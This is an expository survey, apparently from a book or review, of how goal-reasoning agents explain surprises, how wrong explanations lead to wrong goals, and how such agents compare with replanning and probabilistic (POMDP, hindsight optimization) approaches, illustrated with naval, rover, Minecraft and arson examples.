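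An agent that takes arson for an accident is wrong about the cause. An agent can also identify the kind of event correctly but be wrong about when it happened or who was responsible, or it can miss an event altogether. The cases below are hypothetical but follow from how the systems work.

Suppose a patrol robot finds a mine on a path. An enemy soldier laid it an hour ago and left. The robot correctly infers that an enemy laid the mine but wrongly infers that this happened in the last few minutes, so it adopts the goal of getting the squad under cover. It should have marked the mine and moved on. The 2015 version of DiscoverHistory is biased towards this error because it penalizes explanations that place events further in the past. At the rate of observations in the patrol experiment, placing an event an hour back adds about 79 points to the penalty, as much as nearly eight extra assumptions.

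A missed event can leave the agent with an outdated goal. For example, a fallen tree blocks the road, and the robot plans a detour. While the robot can't see them, the soldiers drag the tree away. Since the robot observes nothing unexpected, it has no reason to look for an explanation, and it sets off on the detour while the squad goes straight ahead. The patrol experiment showed that an agent can't avoid missing some events.

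Default assumptions about hidden facts can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose a naval agent assumes that a stretch of water has no mines because nobody has reported any. A ship there starts to sink, and the agent blames a storm, an explanation that fits everything it has observed. It forms the goal of rescuing the crew and takes the shortest route, through the minefield that sank the ship. Rescue may still be the right goal, but an agent that had inferred the mines would first have adopted the goal of clearing a path. The assumption that there were no mines did not cause a separate discrepancy, so the agent had no reason to question it.

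The robot's interpretation of "Enemy sniper" could also lead it to blame the wrong person. Suppose the soldier has seen a second sniper and the robot has not. The sniper the robot knows about, person1, fits the description, so the robot assumes the soldier means him. It then takes cover from person1 and may move into the second sniper's line of fire. Mistakes about identity are especially harmful under Cox's rule, which often means removing the person responsible. For example, an agent that blames a fishing crew for an enemy's mine will pursue the crew while the enemy lays more mines.

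### Why a wrong explanation lasts

An agent accepts an explanation because it fits the evidence so far, so it keeps a wrong one until new evidence contradicts it, which may take a long time. Suppose that in a version of the building site, faulty wiring causes a fire about once every hundred steps, and the agent blames an arsonist. The next fire does not contradict this, because the agent would expect an arsonist who is still free to light another. As with the imagined headwinds in MudWorld, nothing prompts the agent to look for another explanation.

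The agent's goal also affects what it observes next. While it is looking for a culprit, it watches people instead of the wiring, so it is less likely to find the evidence that would correct it. An underwater vehicle that leaves the lane to pursue a fishing boat will not find the second mine that would have made the boat an unlikely culprit. But in the worked example in Aha and colleagues' volume, the agent saw every block and every fire throughout, so chasing the arsonist did not limit what it observed.

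Achieving the goal can then seem to confirm the explanation. Suppose the agent arrests an innocent person and sees no fires for ten steps. In Paisner and colleagues' experiment, where the chance of a fire was 40 per cent at each step, ten quiet steps would have had a probability of only 0.6 per cent if the real arsonist were still free. With one accidental fire per hundred steps, the probability is about 90 per cent whether or not the arrest was justified. In that case the quiet period is almost no evidence for the explanation, but an agent that checks only whether it has achieved its goal will record a success.

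When the next fire breaks out, the agent's history already includes the capture of an arsonist. The agent can explain the new fire by assuming that he escaped or had an accomplice. Either explanation requires only one more assumption, whereas blaming the wiring means reconsidering the earlier fires too. The agent may therefore form the goal of catching an accomplice who does not exist.

Correcting a mistaken belief may not remove the beliefs and goals that followed from it. In the same volume, Paisner and colleagues describe an agent that hears that mice are ten feet tall and infers that they live only outdoors and are not afraid of cats. When it sees a real mouse, it can correct the height, but it will keep the other beliefs unless it has recorded where they came from. The same can happen with goals. The goal-driven autonomy framework lets an agent delete goals but doesn't require it to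 remember which belief prompted each one, so an agent could abandon the arson explanation and still have the goal of catching the arsonist. Recording the sources of beliefs and testing rival explanations can help an agent recover, but it has to be designed to do both.

### What the experiments measured

None of these experiments measured how often a wrong explanation leads to a wrong goal. Molineaux and Aha measured the accuracy of explanations in the patrol domain, but not the goals they led to. Paisner and colleagues measured the results of different goals, but their agent had only a correct explanation for the fires. The work on recognising problems assumes that the agent retrieves exactly one explanation for each problem, so the agent cannot choose wrongly between rival explanations. Kondrakunta and colleagues present their results in two simulated domains as evidence that recognising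 problems is effective.

The closest evidence about wrong explanations is that GATAR saved more ships at most delays than an agent that chose its explanations at random. This suggests that poor explanations can harm performance, but the researchers did not report how many of each agent's explanations were right. An agent could also lose ships because of an unlucky arrangement of mines or a slow route.

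Experiments with T-ARTUE provide evidence that an early mistake can persist, though the mistake was about which goal to choose, not what had happened. Powell and colleagues trained it on two naval scenarios, for 30 trials each, and repeated the training ten times. A program acting as the expert answered T-ARTUE's questions and criticised each wrong choice of goal with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.6 or 1. When the program criticised every error, T-ARTUE maintained 90 per cent of the best possible performance after five trials in one scenario and after 15 in the other. With less criticism, it learned more slowly but was not much worse in the long run. With none, it sometimes failed catastrophically because of an early mistaken assumption that it could not correct by asking questions.

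A likely reason is how T-ARTUE decides when to ask a question. T-ARTUE is less likely to consult the expert the more closely a situation matches a stored case, so an agent that has stored the wrong goal for a familiar situation will seldom ask about it. An agent confident in a wrong explanation could have the same difficulty, but this experiment did not test that.

Counting wrong goals would also require a standard for correct ones, and Kondrakunta and colleagues point out that there is no accepted definition of a correct set of goals outside a particular problem. Even with one, the number of wrong explanations would not equal the number of wrong goals, because different causes can call for the same response. Of GATAR's seven patterns for unexpected mines, five can lead to the goal of clearing the area. A vehicle that attributes an enemy ship's mines to the tide may therefore still clear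 them, but it will not pursue the ship.

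## Testing and revising an explanation

A vehicle that attributes an enemy's mines to the tide may lose little if it discovers its mistake quickly. An agent can limit the harm of a wrong explanation by retracting it when a later observation contradicts it, keeping several explanations at once, choosing a goal that is good under all of them, or observing more before committing. Retraction requires the least of the agent, but it helps little unless the agent's goals change along with its beliefs.

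### Goals that have lost their reason

DiscoverHistory can retract an event or an assumption that a later observation contradicts. In the 2012 experiments, the agent then replanned from the corrected history. People had given that agent its tasks, so a retraction could not make them pointless. An agent that forms its own goals can keep pursuing one after retracting the explanation that prompted it, such as looking for an arsonist after learning that faulty wiring started the fire.

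How long an agent keeps such a goal depends on how firmly it commits to its goals. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, a paper on agents that have beliefs, desires and intentions, describes two kinds of commitment. An agent with fanatical commitment keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. An agent with relativized commitment may also drop the goal when it believes that specified conditions hold. The fanatical agent could hunt for its arsonist indefinitely, since failing to find someone doesn't prove that they can't be found. The agent with relativized commitment could stop as soon as it learned about the wiring, if its designer had made rejecting the arson explanation one of those conditions.

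However, dropping the goal is not always right. A vehicle that set out to clear an area because it thought an aircraft had mined it should carry on when it learns that a ship did. The agent may also have to undo what it has already done. If it has detained a fishing crew, dropping the goal of apprehending them does not release them, so it needs a new goal to do that. The original discrepancy also still needs an explanation. If an agent clears a suspect in a series of block fires, something is still setting the blocks on fire, so it should keep looking for the cause and not just return to its building work.

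The program could use de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system to track which assumptions support a goal. It would record a justification that derives the goal from the explanation, and the goal's label would then contain every set of assumptions that supports it. If new evidence ruled out all those sets, the label would be empty and the agent could drop the goal, but if even one set remained, the agent would still have a reason to pursue it.

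### Goal monitors

In *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (2019), Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox connect goals to explanations more directly. They added DiscoverHistory to MIDCA, the agent design also used for the burning blocks and the minefields, and tested the result in Minecraft, a video game in which a character gathers materials and avoids dangers. The character, Steve, is walking to a tree when his health suddenly drops. DiscoverHistory returns two explanations: an unseen skeleton archer shot him from a neighbouring tile, or he set off an unseen arrow trap there.

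Each explanation consists of an event, which is over, and an assumed fact, which may still hold. The agent watches the assumed fact, because it can still check whether there is a skeleton or a trap beside it. It forms one general goal in response to the discrepancy and a subgoal for each explanation, in this case to remove the skeleton or to remove the trap. It then sorts the explanations by a measure such as how likely or how dangerous they are, and pursues the subgoal that comes first. For each assumed fact it creates a goal monitor, which ties the fact to the subgoal and the general goal. Two rules govern what happens next:

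- If the agent observes the fact, it switches to the subgoal tied to it.
- If the agent comes to believe that the fact is false, it deletes that subgoal. If it was pursuing the subgoal, it turns to the next one, and if none remains, it abandons the general goal.

Steve responds to the drop in health by first hunting a skeleton. If he looks at the neighbouring tile and finds no skeleton, he turns to the trap without explaining the drop again. Dannenhauer and colleagues contrast this with PUG, another agent design, which monitors the conditions of the rules that generate its goals and abandons a goal when those conditions change. PUG has no alternative goal ready to replace the abandoned one.

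The rules treat the evidence rather crudely. Seeing a trap does not prove that it caused the injury, since a skeleton may also be nearby. The second rule, as published, also does not distinguish between a skeleton that was never there and one that shot Steve and moved on. The agent drops the skeleton as a target in both cases, although its explanation is wrong only in the first.

For the test, Steve had to collect wood from seven trees on a ten-by-ten grid with five skeletons and zero, two, four or six traps. He could see a skeleton or a trap only by facing it and performing a sensing action. He had three lives, and when he died he lost his belongings and returned to the start but kept credit for the trees he had harvested. The researchers generated 50 random problems for each number of traps and gave the same problems to three agents. One had goal monitors, one explained discrepancies and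 formed goals without monitoring them, and one was an ordinary planner that ignored its injuries and went on collecting wood.

Without traps, the two explaining agents performed almost equally well, because their initial guess, a skeleton, was right. With traps, the agent with monitors did better, because the agent without them kept looking for a skeleton and died before it dealt with the trap. The agent without monitors could not give up its explanation, so at six traps it did slightly worse than the planner that had no explanations.

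That agent was easy to beat because it never changed its goal in response to what DiscoverHistory found. An agent that reran the algorithm after each surprise might also have reached the trap. The experiment shows that an agent benefits from being able to abandon a mistaken goal, but not whether keeping the rival goals ready is better than working out a new explanation when the old one fails. The domain also had only two possible causes of injury, each with a single fact to check.

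### Acting before the cause is known

An agent can hold explanations in reserve only if it generates several. DiscoverHistory can do this, though the 2012 agent kept only the first explanation. *Knowledge Engineering for Planning-Based Hypothesis Generation* (2014) extends the idea of diagnosis as planning. Its planner generates several hypotheses, for example about what has happened to a hospital patient, and ranks them by cost. It can also discard an observation, leaving it unexplained, but hypotheses that discard fewer observations count as more plausible. The agent therefore need not reject an otherwise good explanation because of one faulty reading.

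Task and colleagues divide the differences between consistent explanations into important and unimportant ones. An agent choosing a goal needs to distinguish only between explanations that call for different responses. Often one response suits all the consistent explanations. For example, putting out a fire is sensible whether it was an accident or arson. But a response broad enough for every explanation may be more than the true one requires. Torta and Theseider Dupré, in *Abductive Problem Solving with Abstractions*, give the example of replacing an entire subsystem because the repairer doesn't know which part has failed.

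When no single response is clearly best, the agent can compare expected costs. The figures in this example are invented. The agent has put out a fire on the building site, which was an accident with probability 0.7 and arson with probability 0.3. An arsonist will cause a loss of 20 if the agent ignores him. A search costs 4 and prevents that loss. An inspection of the site costs 1 and determines the cause.

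| Response | Cost if accident | Cost if arson | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the possibility of arson | 0 | 20 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
| Search at once | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Inspect, and search only if it was arson | 1 | 5 | 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 |

Acting as if the accident were certain has the highest expected loss, even though an accident is more than twice as likely as arson. The most likely explanation is therefore not necessarily the one to act on, because the agent also has to weigh what it could lose if another explanation is true. GATAR, the mine-clearing agent, forms its goal from the most probable explanation, so under this rule it would go back to building.

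The best response depends on the probability of arson, p. Inspecting first has an expected loss of 1 + 4p, compared with 20p for ignoring the possibility and 4 for searching at once. Inspecting first is therefore best when p is between about 6 and 75 per cent. Outside that range, the agent is already sure enough to skip the inspection.

An inspection is worth less if it is unreliable or delays the search. If it mistakes arson for an accident one time in five, the expected cost rises to 3.16, which is still better than searching at once. If it misses arson more than three times in eight, the agent should skip it. If an arsonist does further damage worth 6 during the inspection, inspecting first has no advantage over searching at once. These calculations need reasonable estimates of the probabilities and losses, which neither DiscoverHistory nor the goal monitors supply. Dannenhauer and colleagues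 suggest, as future work, calculating a probability for each hypothesis, which the monitor could use to decide whether the goal should change.

### Choosing what to observe

The imaginary inspection settles the cause whatever it finds, but many real observations are informative only if they come out a certain way. *What Sensing Tells Us* (McIlraith and Scherl, 2000) presents a formal theory of such tests and illustrates it with car repair. In this theory, a test consists of conditions for the agent to establish and something for it to sense. Suppose the car won't start, and the candidates are a dead battery, a faulty solenoid (the switch that feeds power to the starter motor) and an empty tank. The driver turns on the radio and listens. If it plays, the battery isn't dead. If it is silent, all three candidates remain possible, because the radio may be broken.

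McIlraith and Scherl call a test discriminating if every possible outcome refutes at least one candidate. If the two candidates are that the tank is empty and that it is not, checking the fuel is discriminating because either result refutes one of them. For the driver's original three candidates, checking the fuel is only a relevant test, like listening to the radio, meaning that it may or may not refute a candidate. Ideally, a test would eliminate half of the candidates whatever the outcome.

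The driver learns more from the silent radio if he requires an explanation to include a cause for the silence, not just be consistent with it. A dead battery explains both the silence and the failure to start, but an empty tank explains only the failure to start, so he would also have to assume a broken radio.

When several tests are available, the agent can choose the one it expects to leave the least uncertainty. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program that does this for machines with faulty components, choosing the measurement that minimizes the expected entropy of the candidate explanations. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. It is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With four equally likely candidates, it is 2 bits. A measurement that separates them into two pairs leaves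 1 bit. Checking a single candidate is worse, because it leaves 0 bits a quarter of the time and 1.58 bits otherwise, an average of 1.19. Besides its model of the machine, the program needs to know beforehand only how likely each component is to fail.

Entropy does not reflect what the agent will do with the answer. Torta and Theseider Dupré argue that an agent should distinguish between explanations only as far as the improvement in its choice of action justifies the cost of observing. In their invented medical example, treating one disease without knowing its subtype costs 6, and treating either subtype specifically costs 4. Finding out the subtype is therefore worth at most 2, and no laboratory test costs less than that. The doctor should treat the disease without testing for the subtype, even though a test would reduce the entropy.

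Torta and Theseider Dupré's procedure chooses in each round whether to observe, act or stop, and they point out that acting is sometimes the main way to find the cause. If a mechanic fits a new battery and the car starts, he has identified the fault and repaired it in one step, but if the guess was wrong, he has paid for a battery the car didn't need. Observation takes time as well as money, and they mention the cost of an idle machine, the danger to an untreated patient and the possibility that a defence comes too late.

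Tests can also be dangerous, and the danger may depend on the fact being tested. McIlraith and Scherl consider a driver who suspects either a faulty spark plug or a gas leak. Making the plug spark would test it, but if there is a leak, the car will explode. Their definition allows only tests that would be safe under every candidate explanation. The same rule would forbid a patrol robot from putting its head round a corner to check for a sniper. But the rule ignores probability, so it prohibits the spark test even when a leak is very unlikely. The 2026 agent that learned the hidden rules of business software avoided the danger by experimenting in a fresh copy.

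Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reasoning in an Open-World Environment*, provide some evidence of how much explanations depend on the quality of observations. In their simulated world, a character called the vandal carries out a task and leaves traces for a detective to investigate. One component of the detective explores the area, and another uses what the explorer has seen to answer multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about what the vandal was doing. The researchers compared a trained explorer with an ideal one that had access to the vandal's true path. With the ideal explorer, one of the better answering models improved from 65.3 to 77.8 per cent overall, and from 43.1 to 71.8 per cent on questions about the vandal's main goal. The simplest model rose from 28.8 per cent, barely above chance, to 66.1 per cent.

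Exploring for longer helped much less than exploring better. Raising the limit from 500 steps to 5,000 improved the trained explorer only marginally, and it took far longer and gathered much irrelevant information. It had the question but not the answers that were still possible, so it could not look for the trace that would distinguish them. Xu and colleagues regard this separation of exploring from reasoning as a major limitation. The models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards, so the percentages matter less than the gap between the two explorers.

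### How often to reconsider

An agent that tests its explanations will keep finding reasons to doubt them, and responding to every one can be as harmful as ignoring them all. For example, a security robot might start midway between two rooms, each ten steps away, with a suspect in each. If the likelier culprit changes every four steps and the robot always heads for that suspect, it will reach neither room.

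Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by filling holes. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, and a cautious one reconsiders at every opportunity. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, and bold agents when it changed slowly. By analogy, an agent whose candidate explanations seldom change should complete more of its plan before checking whether its explanation still holds.

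The check also takes computation. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani distinguishes reconsidering an intention, which reopens the question, from revising it, which replaces the plan with another. An agent needs a rule for when to reconsider, and applying that rule must take much less computation than deliberating, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time. Such a rule will sometimes lead the agent to reopen a question only to reach the same answer. Cariani proposes that the agent reconsider whenever an option incompatible with its plan looks valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no computation.

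A goal monitor takes little work, since the agent only has to notice whether a particular fact has turned up. But the monitors in Minecraft trigger a change of goal immediately. When Steve sees a trap, he changes his goal without checking whether the skeleton is still the greater danger or whether he has nearly dealt with it. If the monitor only prompted him to reconsider his goal, he could take account of the work already done.

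Suppose no inspection is possible in the invented fire, so the agent begins a search, which is worthwhile if the probability of arson is above 4/20, or 20 per cent. Halfway through, new evidence lowers the probability to 15 per cent. That is too low to start a search, but the agent should finish this one, because only 2 of the 4 remains to be spent and giving up now means an expected loss of 3. If the probability had fallen below 10 per cent, it should have stopped. An agent that applied the original threshold at every step would abandon searches it ought to complete.

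An agent can also fail to make progress without changing its goal. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, describe this in agents built on language models and call it belief trapping. Their system keeps an explicit record of what the agent believes about the world and of the questions and tasks that remain. It checks each update for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, and concentrates on one open item at a time so that the agent does not drift between them. Over a window of recent steps it calculates a health score,

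H = 1 − max over both types of item of P · max(S, R),

where P is the share of a given type of item (questions or tasks) that has stayed open throughout, S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the agent's picture of the world returns to an earlier state. On diagnostic tasks, a large enough change in the agent's confidence counts as progress. An agent that swings back and forth between two suspects therefore appears to be making progress, and S is low. If its picture of the world otherwise stays the same, R is high, so the score still falls.

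When the score drops below a threshold and an unanswered question is the obstacle, the system keeps the agent on that question and requires it to seek new evidence that distinguishes between the possibilities. Luo and colleagues tested the system with three language models on four benchmarks, two of them diagnostic, and it had the best overall result in every case. On one of the diagnostic benchmarks, its largest relative improvement over the strongest competitor was 38 per cent. Performance fell when they removed the consistency check or the recovery step, which suggests that keeping an explicit record of beliefs was not enough alone.

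## Does explaining beat replanning or probabilistic planning?

Explaining a surprise takes more work than replanning, and an agent that only replans may do nearly as well. Probabilistic planning is a more ambitious alternative, in which the agent keeps a probability for each state the world might be in and chooses the action that does best on average. Such an agent never has to settle on one explanation, and some researchers argue that it doesn't need a separate procedure for forming goals either.

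### The same agent without its explanations

In 2012 Molineaux and colleagues tested the value of explanation by comparing DHAgent with a copy that could not call DiscoverHistory. When an observation differed from its prediction, the copy replanned from the latest observation, keeping any hidden facts consistent with the events its planner had predicted so far. It never assumed a hidden fact to explain a surprise.

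The researchers designed both test domains to include events triggered by hidden facts, so neither agent could foresee everything when it planned. In the rover domain, three rovers each had to reach a destination on the six-by-six grid, crossing at least three locations. A rover covered in sand could neither observe its location nor recharge. In the satellite domain, three satellites had to take eight images of targets from a set of 20. The satellites faced supernovae, fuel leaks, and turns delayed by motor faults. A satellite without fuel could achieve nothing more.

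Each location in the rover domain had a 10 per cent chance of each hazard (pit, sand and wind), so about 27 per cent of locations had at least one. The corresponding probability for the satellites was 30 per cent. The researchers generated 25 random problems in each domain and measured the percentage of goals each agent achieved. The goal counts in the table are calculated from those percentages.

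| Domain | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rovers (75 goals) | 65.3% (49 goals) | 78.7% (59 goals) |
| Satellites (200 goals) | 52.5% (105 goals) | 76.0% (152 goals) |

A paired t-test, which compares the agents problem by problem, gave a p-value of 0.001 for the rovers and a smaller one for the satellites, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

Molineaux and colleagues then varied the probability of each rover hazard from 0 to 0.3. With no hazards, both agents achieved every goal. Both did worse as hazards became more common, but the relative advantage of explanation grew. DHAgent achieved goals about 20 per cent more often than its copy at a probability of 0.1, and 50 per cent more often at 0.3, where about two-thirds of the locations had at least one hazard. DHAgent's initial assumption that the ground was safe was often wrong, but unlike its copy,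 it could correct the assumption after a surprise.

The agents differed in nothing else, so the experiment is good evidence that explanation helped this agent in these worlds. But the worlds suited explanation, because the agent's model included every kind of event that could occur and its observations were always correct. Hazards also stayed where they were, so a correct inference about a pit remained useful.

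A simpler remedy, such as giving the copy a rule to dig whenever a drive failed, might have closed part of the gap, but the researchers did not test a replanner of that kind. Such a rule would not help a sand-covered rover that has lost track of its position.

### ARTUE against a fixed goal

DHAgent kept the tasks that people had given it. ARTUE, the earlier agent, forms its own goals, and its tests compare it with agents that cannot change theirs. Molineaux and colleagues ran the first of these tests in 2010 in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator that the University of Southern California developed and Navy officers use for training. Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues describe how they adapted it for research on agents in *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox* (2009).

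McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, summarise the three scenarios (GDA stands for goal-driven autonomy):

- In Scouting, a ship is identifying nearby vessels when a submarine attacks, and it should then find and destroy the submarine.
- In Iceberg, a ship is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm begins. It should seek shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship.
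- In SubHunt, a ship hunts a submarine and must also sweep the mines that the submarine lays.

The 2010 paper reports that each of ARTUE's components was necessary to its performance. A later paper, *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations*, added scenarios from Battle of Survival, a strategy game. ARTUE outperformed an agent that planned once in advance and another that replanned for its original goal whenever it met a discrepancy. The advantage appeared in scenarios that required reasoning about unobserved objects and facts or that offered opportunities outside the current mission.

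Paredes and Ruml, in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, describe the three Battle of Survival scenarios. In the first, the agent gathers titanium and may find a closer deposit than the one it knows about. In the second, it escorts a harvesting vehicle past enemies that it sees only when they attack, too late to deploy defences. In the third, it explores a map on which blocked paths make some goals unachievable.

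These results reflect two abilities, explaining a surprise and changing goals. An agent that replans only to deliver its cargo has no reason to rescue anybody, however well it understands the storm. If the score rewards rescues, that agent loses because of its goal. The scenarios with opportunities outside the mission are therefore stronger evidence for flexible goals than for explanation.

### A probability for every possible state

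The probabilistic alternative usually represents the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The designer specifies T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a turns state s into state s′; O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent then observes o; and a reward or cost for each step. The agent has a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After each action and observation, it calculates

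b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a).

The sum predicts how probable each new state is before the agent observes anything. Multiplying by O favours the states that fit the observation. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is the filtering step described earlier, with probabilities in place of a set of possible states.

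Belief tracking can handle the wheel that slips on one attempt in five, which the 2012 version of DiscoverHistory had no natural way to represent. Suppose a rover initially assigns a 10 per cent probability to being in a pit that it can't drive out of. After one failed drive, the probability of a pit is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36 per cent. After a second failure it is 74 per cent, and after a third, 93 per cent. Over the same three failures, the probability that the next attempt will work falls from 51 per cent to 21 and then 5. The agent can weigh these chances against the energy needed to dig, so it may try again after the first failure and dig after the second, without ever having to decide that there is a pit.

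The belief can be too large to store. Three possible hazards at each of 36 locations allow 2¹⁰⁸ combinations, more than 10³². If the hazards are independent, the agent can start with 108 probabilities, but its observations soon create dependencies. If either a pit or a faulty compass could have caused a failed drive, evidence against one makes the other more probable. Agents therefore often approximate the belief with a sample of possible states, known as particles.

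SDR, a planner by Shani and Brafman, falls between replanning and probabilistic planning. It can discard possible starting states that an observation rules out, but it does not estimate which of the remaining states are more probable. For example, it treats a pit as merely possible whether the drive has failed once or three times.

Molineaux and colleagues did not compare DHAgent with SDR or with Contingent-FF, another planner for partially observable worlds. They say that neither planner supports deterministic exogenous events or domains where no plan is sure to succeed, even if its later steps depend on what the agent observes. Their test domains had both features.

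### The most probable explanation

A probabilistic agent can still produce a single explanation. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, review the standard methods for finding one. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables that records how the probability of each depends on the variables that directly influence it. The most probable explanation is the most likely combination of values for all the unobserved variables, given the observations. A maximum a posteriori assignment is the most likely combination for a chosen set of those variables, such as a patient's possible diseases.

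Acting on the most probable explanation can be a mistake, especially when several less probable ones require the same response. Suppose a vehicle finds a stray mine and assigns a probability of 40 per cent to a fishing boat having laid it, and 20 per cent each to an enemy ship, aircraft and submarine. The fishing boat is the most probable explanation, but there is a 60 per cent probability that an enemy laid the mine. GATAR would pursue the fishing boat, whereas an agent that planned using the probabilities of all four explanations could prepare for an enemy.

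A complete explanation is also unlikely to be right in every detail. One with 20 independent details, each 90 per cent likely to be right, is entirely right only about 12 per cent of the time. Yuan and colleagues object to both methods mainly because they include too much. A patient rarely has more than a few diseases at once, but a maximum a posteriori assignment over dozens of diseases must state whether the patient has each one. Methods that consider one cause at a time miss combinations of causes.

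Yuan and colleagues therefore look for a partial explanation x of the evidence e that maximizes the generalized Bayes factor,

P(e | x) / P(e | not x),

which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false. For the rover after one failed drive, the factor for a pit is 1 / 0.2 = 5. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as wind at a distant location that is as likely to be windy as not, lowers it to about 4.1, so the method leaves the wind out. The pit still has a probability of only 36 per cent at that point. It explains the failure well, but that is not enough reason to dig.

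### Patrolling without a goal to patrol

Wheeler Ruml's group at the University of New Hampshire argues that a suitable planner can replace the explicit goal reasoning in ARTUE. Their planners use hindsight optimization, which chooses each action as follows:

1. Sample several possible worlds from the agent's belief, settling where the hidden objects are and how future chance events turn out.
2. For each action available now, find the cheapest continuation in each sampled world, up to a fixed number of steps ahead.
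3. Take the action with the lowest average cost, observe the result, update the belief and start again.

Paredes and Ruml designed Harvester World to imitate the three Battle of Survival scenarios. A harvester earns 50 points for each load of food it brings to base and loses 1 for each move and 10 for meeting an enemy. In one test, the harvester was heading for food seven cells away when it found some at the fourth cell and took that home instead. In another, it brought a defender along before any enemy had appeared, because some of its planner's sampled worlds contained enemies. In the third, it switched to another food source after obstacles cut off the first. The agent was maximizing the same score throughout, though an observer might say that it changed its goals.

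Paredes and Ruml demonstrated the first and third scenarios on one map each and the escort scenario on ten, and reported no comparisons with other agents. They also gave the planner the enemy's exact movement rules.

McKenney and Ruml went further with Navy Defense, a domain closer to ARTUE's. A Navy ship protects four cargo ships from between one and three hidden submarines on a seven-by-seven grid. It can detect only submarines in neighbouring cells and does not know how many there are. Moving costs 1, damage to a cargo ship costs 20 and losing one costs 80. The researchers compared the following agents:

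| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Static | Stays where it is |
| Random | Chooses actions at random |
| Patrol | Follows a fixed rectangular course, much like ARTUE's plan-once rival |
| Reactive | Patrols, but moves to protect a cargo ship after an attack nearby, much like ARTUE's replanning rival |
| Paranoid | Uses hindsight optimization but never updates its belief |
| Hindsight | Uses hindsight optimization and updates its belief |
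| Omniscient | Uses the same planner but can see every submarine |

Each agent played 200 random worlds three times, for 30 steps each time. Hindsight had a lower average cost than every agent except Omniscient. Paranoid had a much lower cost than Reactive, so planning over imagined submarines helped even without learning from observations. The further improvement from Paranoid to Hindsight came from updating the belief.

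McKenney and Ruml did not give the ship a goal of patrolling, but it patrolled because submarines threatened different cargo ships in different imagined worlds. In another case, the ship believed there were no submarines and stayed still to avoid unnecessary movement. When submarines attacked two cargo ships at once, it changed its belief and its behaviour. Unlike the Harvester World planner, this agent had a slightly wrong model of its enemy. It assumed that each submarine pursued one cargo ship until it sank, but the actual submarines switched to whichever cargo ship they could intercept sooner.

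### Does a planner make goal reasoning unnecessary?

McKenney and Ruml also object to the evidence from ARTUE's ablations. Removing a component shows how much ARTUE depends on it, not whether a different design could do without it. An engine stops working without its carburettor, but fuel injection or an electric motor might still be better. The same objection applies to the 2012 test of DHAgent.

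McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE, or any other agent with explicit goal reasoning, in Navy Defense, so their experiment does not establish their claim that hindsight optimization works just as well as goal-driven autonomy. Their method outperformed the same kind of simple baselines that ARTUE had outperformed elsewhere.

They criticise goal-driven autonomy for relying on hand-written goals and principles. But they also wrote the costs in Navy Defense by hand, and those costs include similar judgements, such as that a cargo ship is worth twice as much as the Navy ship. If nobody assigns a cost to leaving sailors to drown, the planner will sail past them, and so would ARTUE if no expert had written a principle about rescue. Both designs depend on somebody having thought of the situation. An advantage of costs is that a planner can weigh them against each other in situations no rule covers.

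Hindsight optimization also undervalues information, because the planner already knows the hidden facts in every world it samples. Paredes and Ruml acknowledge that it may never converge on the best action, however many worlds it samples. In the invented fire from the previous section, arson has a probability of 0.3, a search costs 4 and an inspection costs 1. Suppose the agent can also put off its decision for one step at no cost. After waiting, it does nothing in each imagined accident and searches in each imagined arson, so waiting appears to cost 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, against 2.2 for inspecting first. At the next step, the real agent knows no more than before, so the same calculation favours waiting again, and this repeats until the arsonist strikes. Navy Defense doesn't expose this weakness, because the ship's sonar works automatically and without cost.

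Looking far ahead is also difficult. Hindsight looked only five steps ahead, so on a burning building site its search would capture the benefit of putting out a fire but not of a 20-step search for the arsonist. With five possible actions at each step, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 actions, though a good planner can skip many of them.

Paredes and Ruml accept that a single planner cannot handle very large problems, such as those that emergency responders face. They suggest several levels of planning. In the most familiar arrangement, one planner chooses an action such as "rescue survivors", which another then treats as its goal. Such an agent would come close to goal reasoning under another name, but it would still choose goals differently from the agent Cox proposes. Cox wants the agent to derive a goal from an explanation without comparing plans, whereas McKenney and Ruml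 think only a planner can properly estimate what each outcome would take to achieve.

The dispute is mainly over whether an agent needs separate machinery for goals. Paredes and Ruml explicitly leave aside the part of ARTUE that estimates the state of the world and updates the agent's model, and McKenney and Ruml use the belief state to detect and explain discrepancies. Both sides accept that an agent has to infer hidden facts from what it observes, but they differ over whether to represent the result as one history or many weighted possibilities.

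### What a single explanation is good for

The main argument for explicit explanations is that they are compact, readable and useful to the rest of the agent. DiscoverHistory explains the stuck rover by removing one predicted move and assuming there is one pit. A planner that works with ordinary facts can use that conclusion immediately. Getting the same conclusion from a set of particles would require another component to find what the particles have in common and decide how much agreement is enough.

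Goal monitors, ARTUE's principles and FoolMeTwice's learning all rely on such definite statements.

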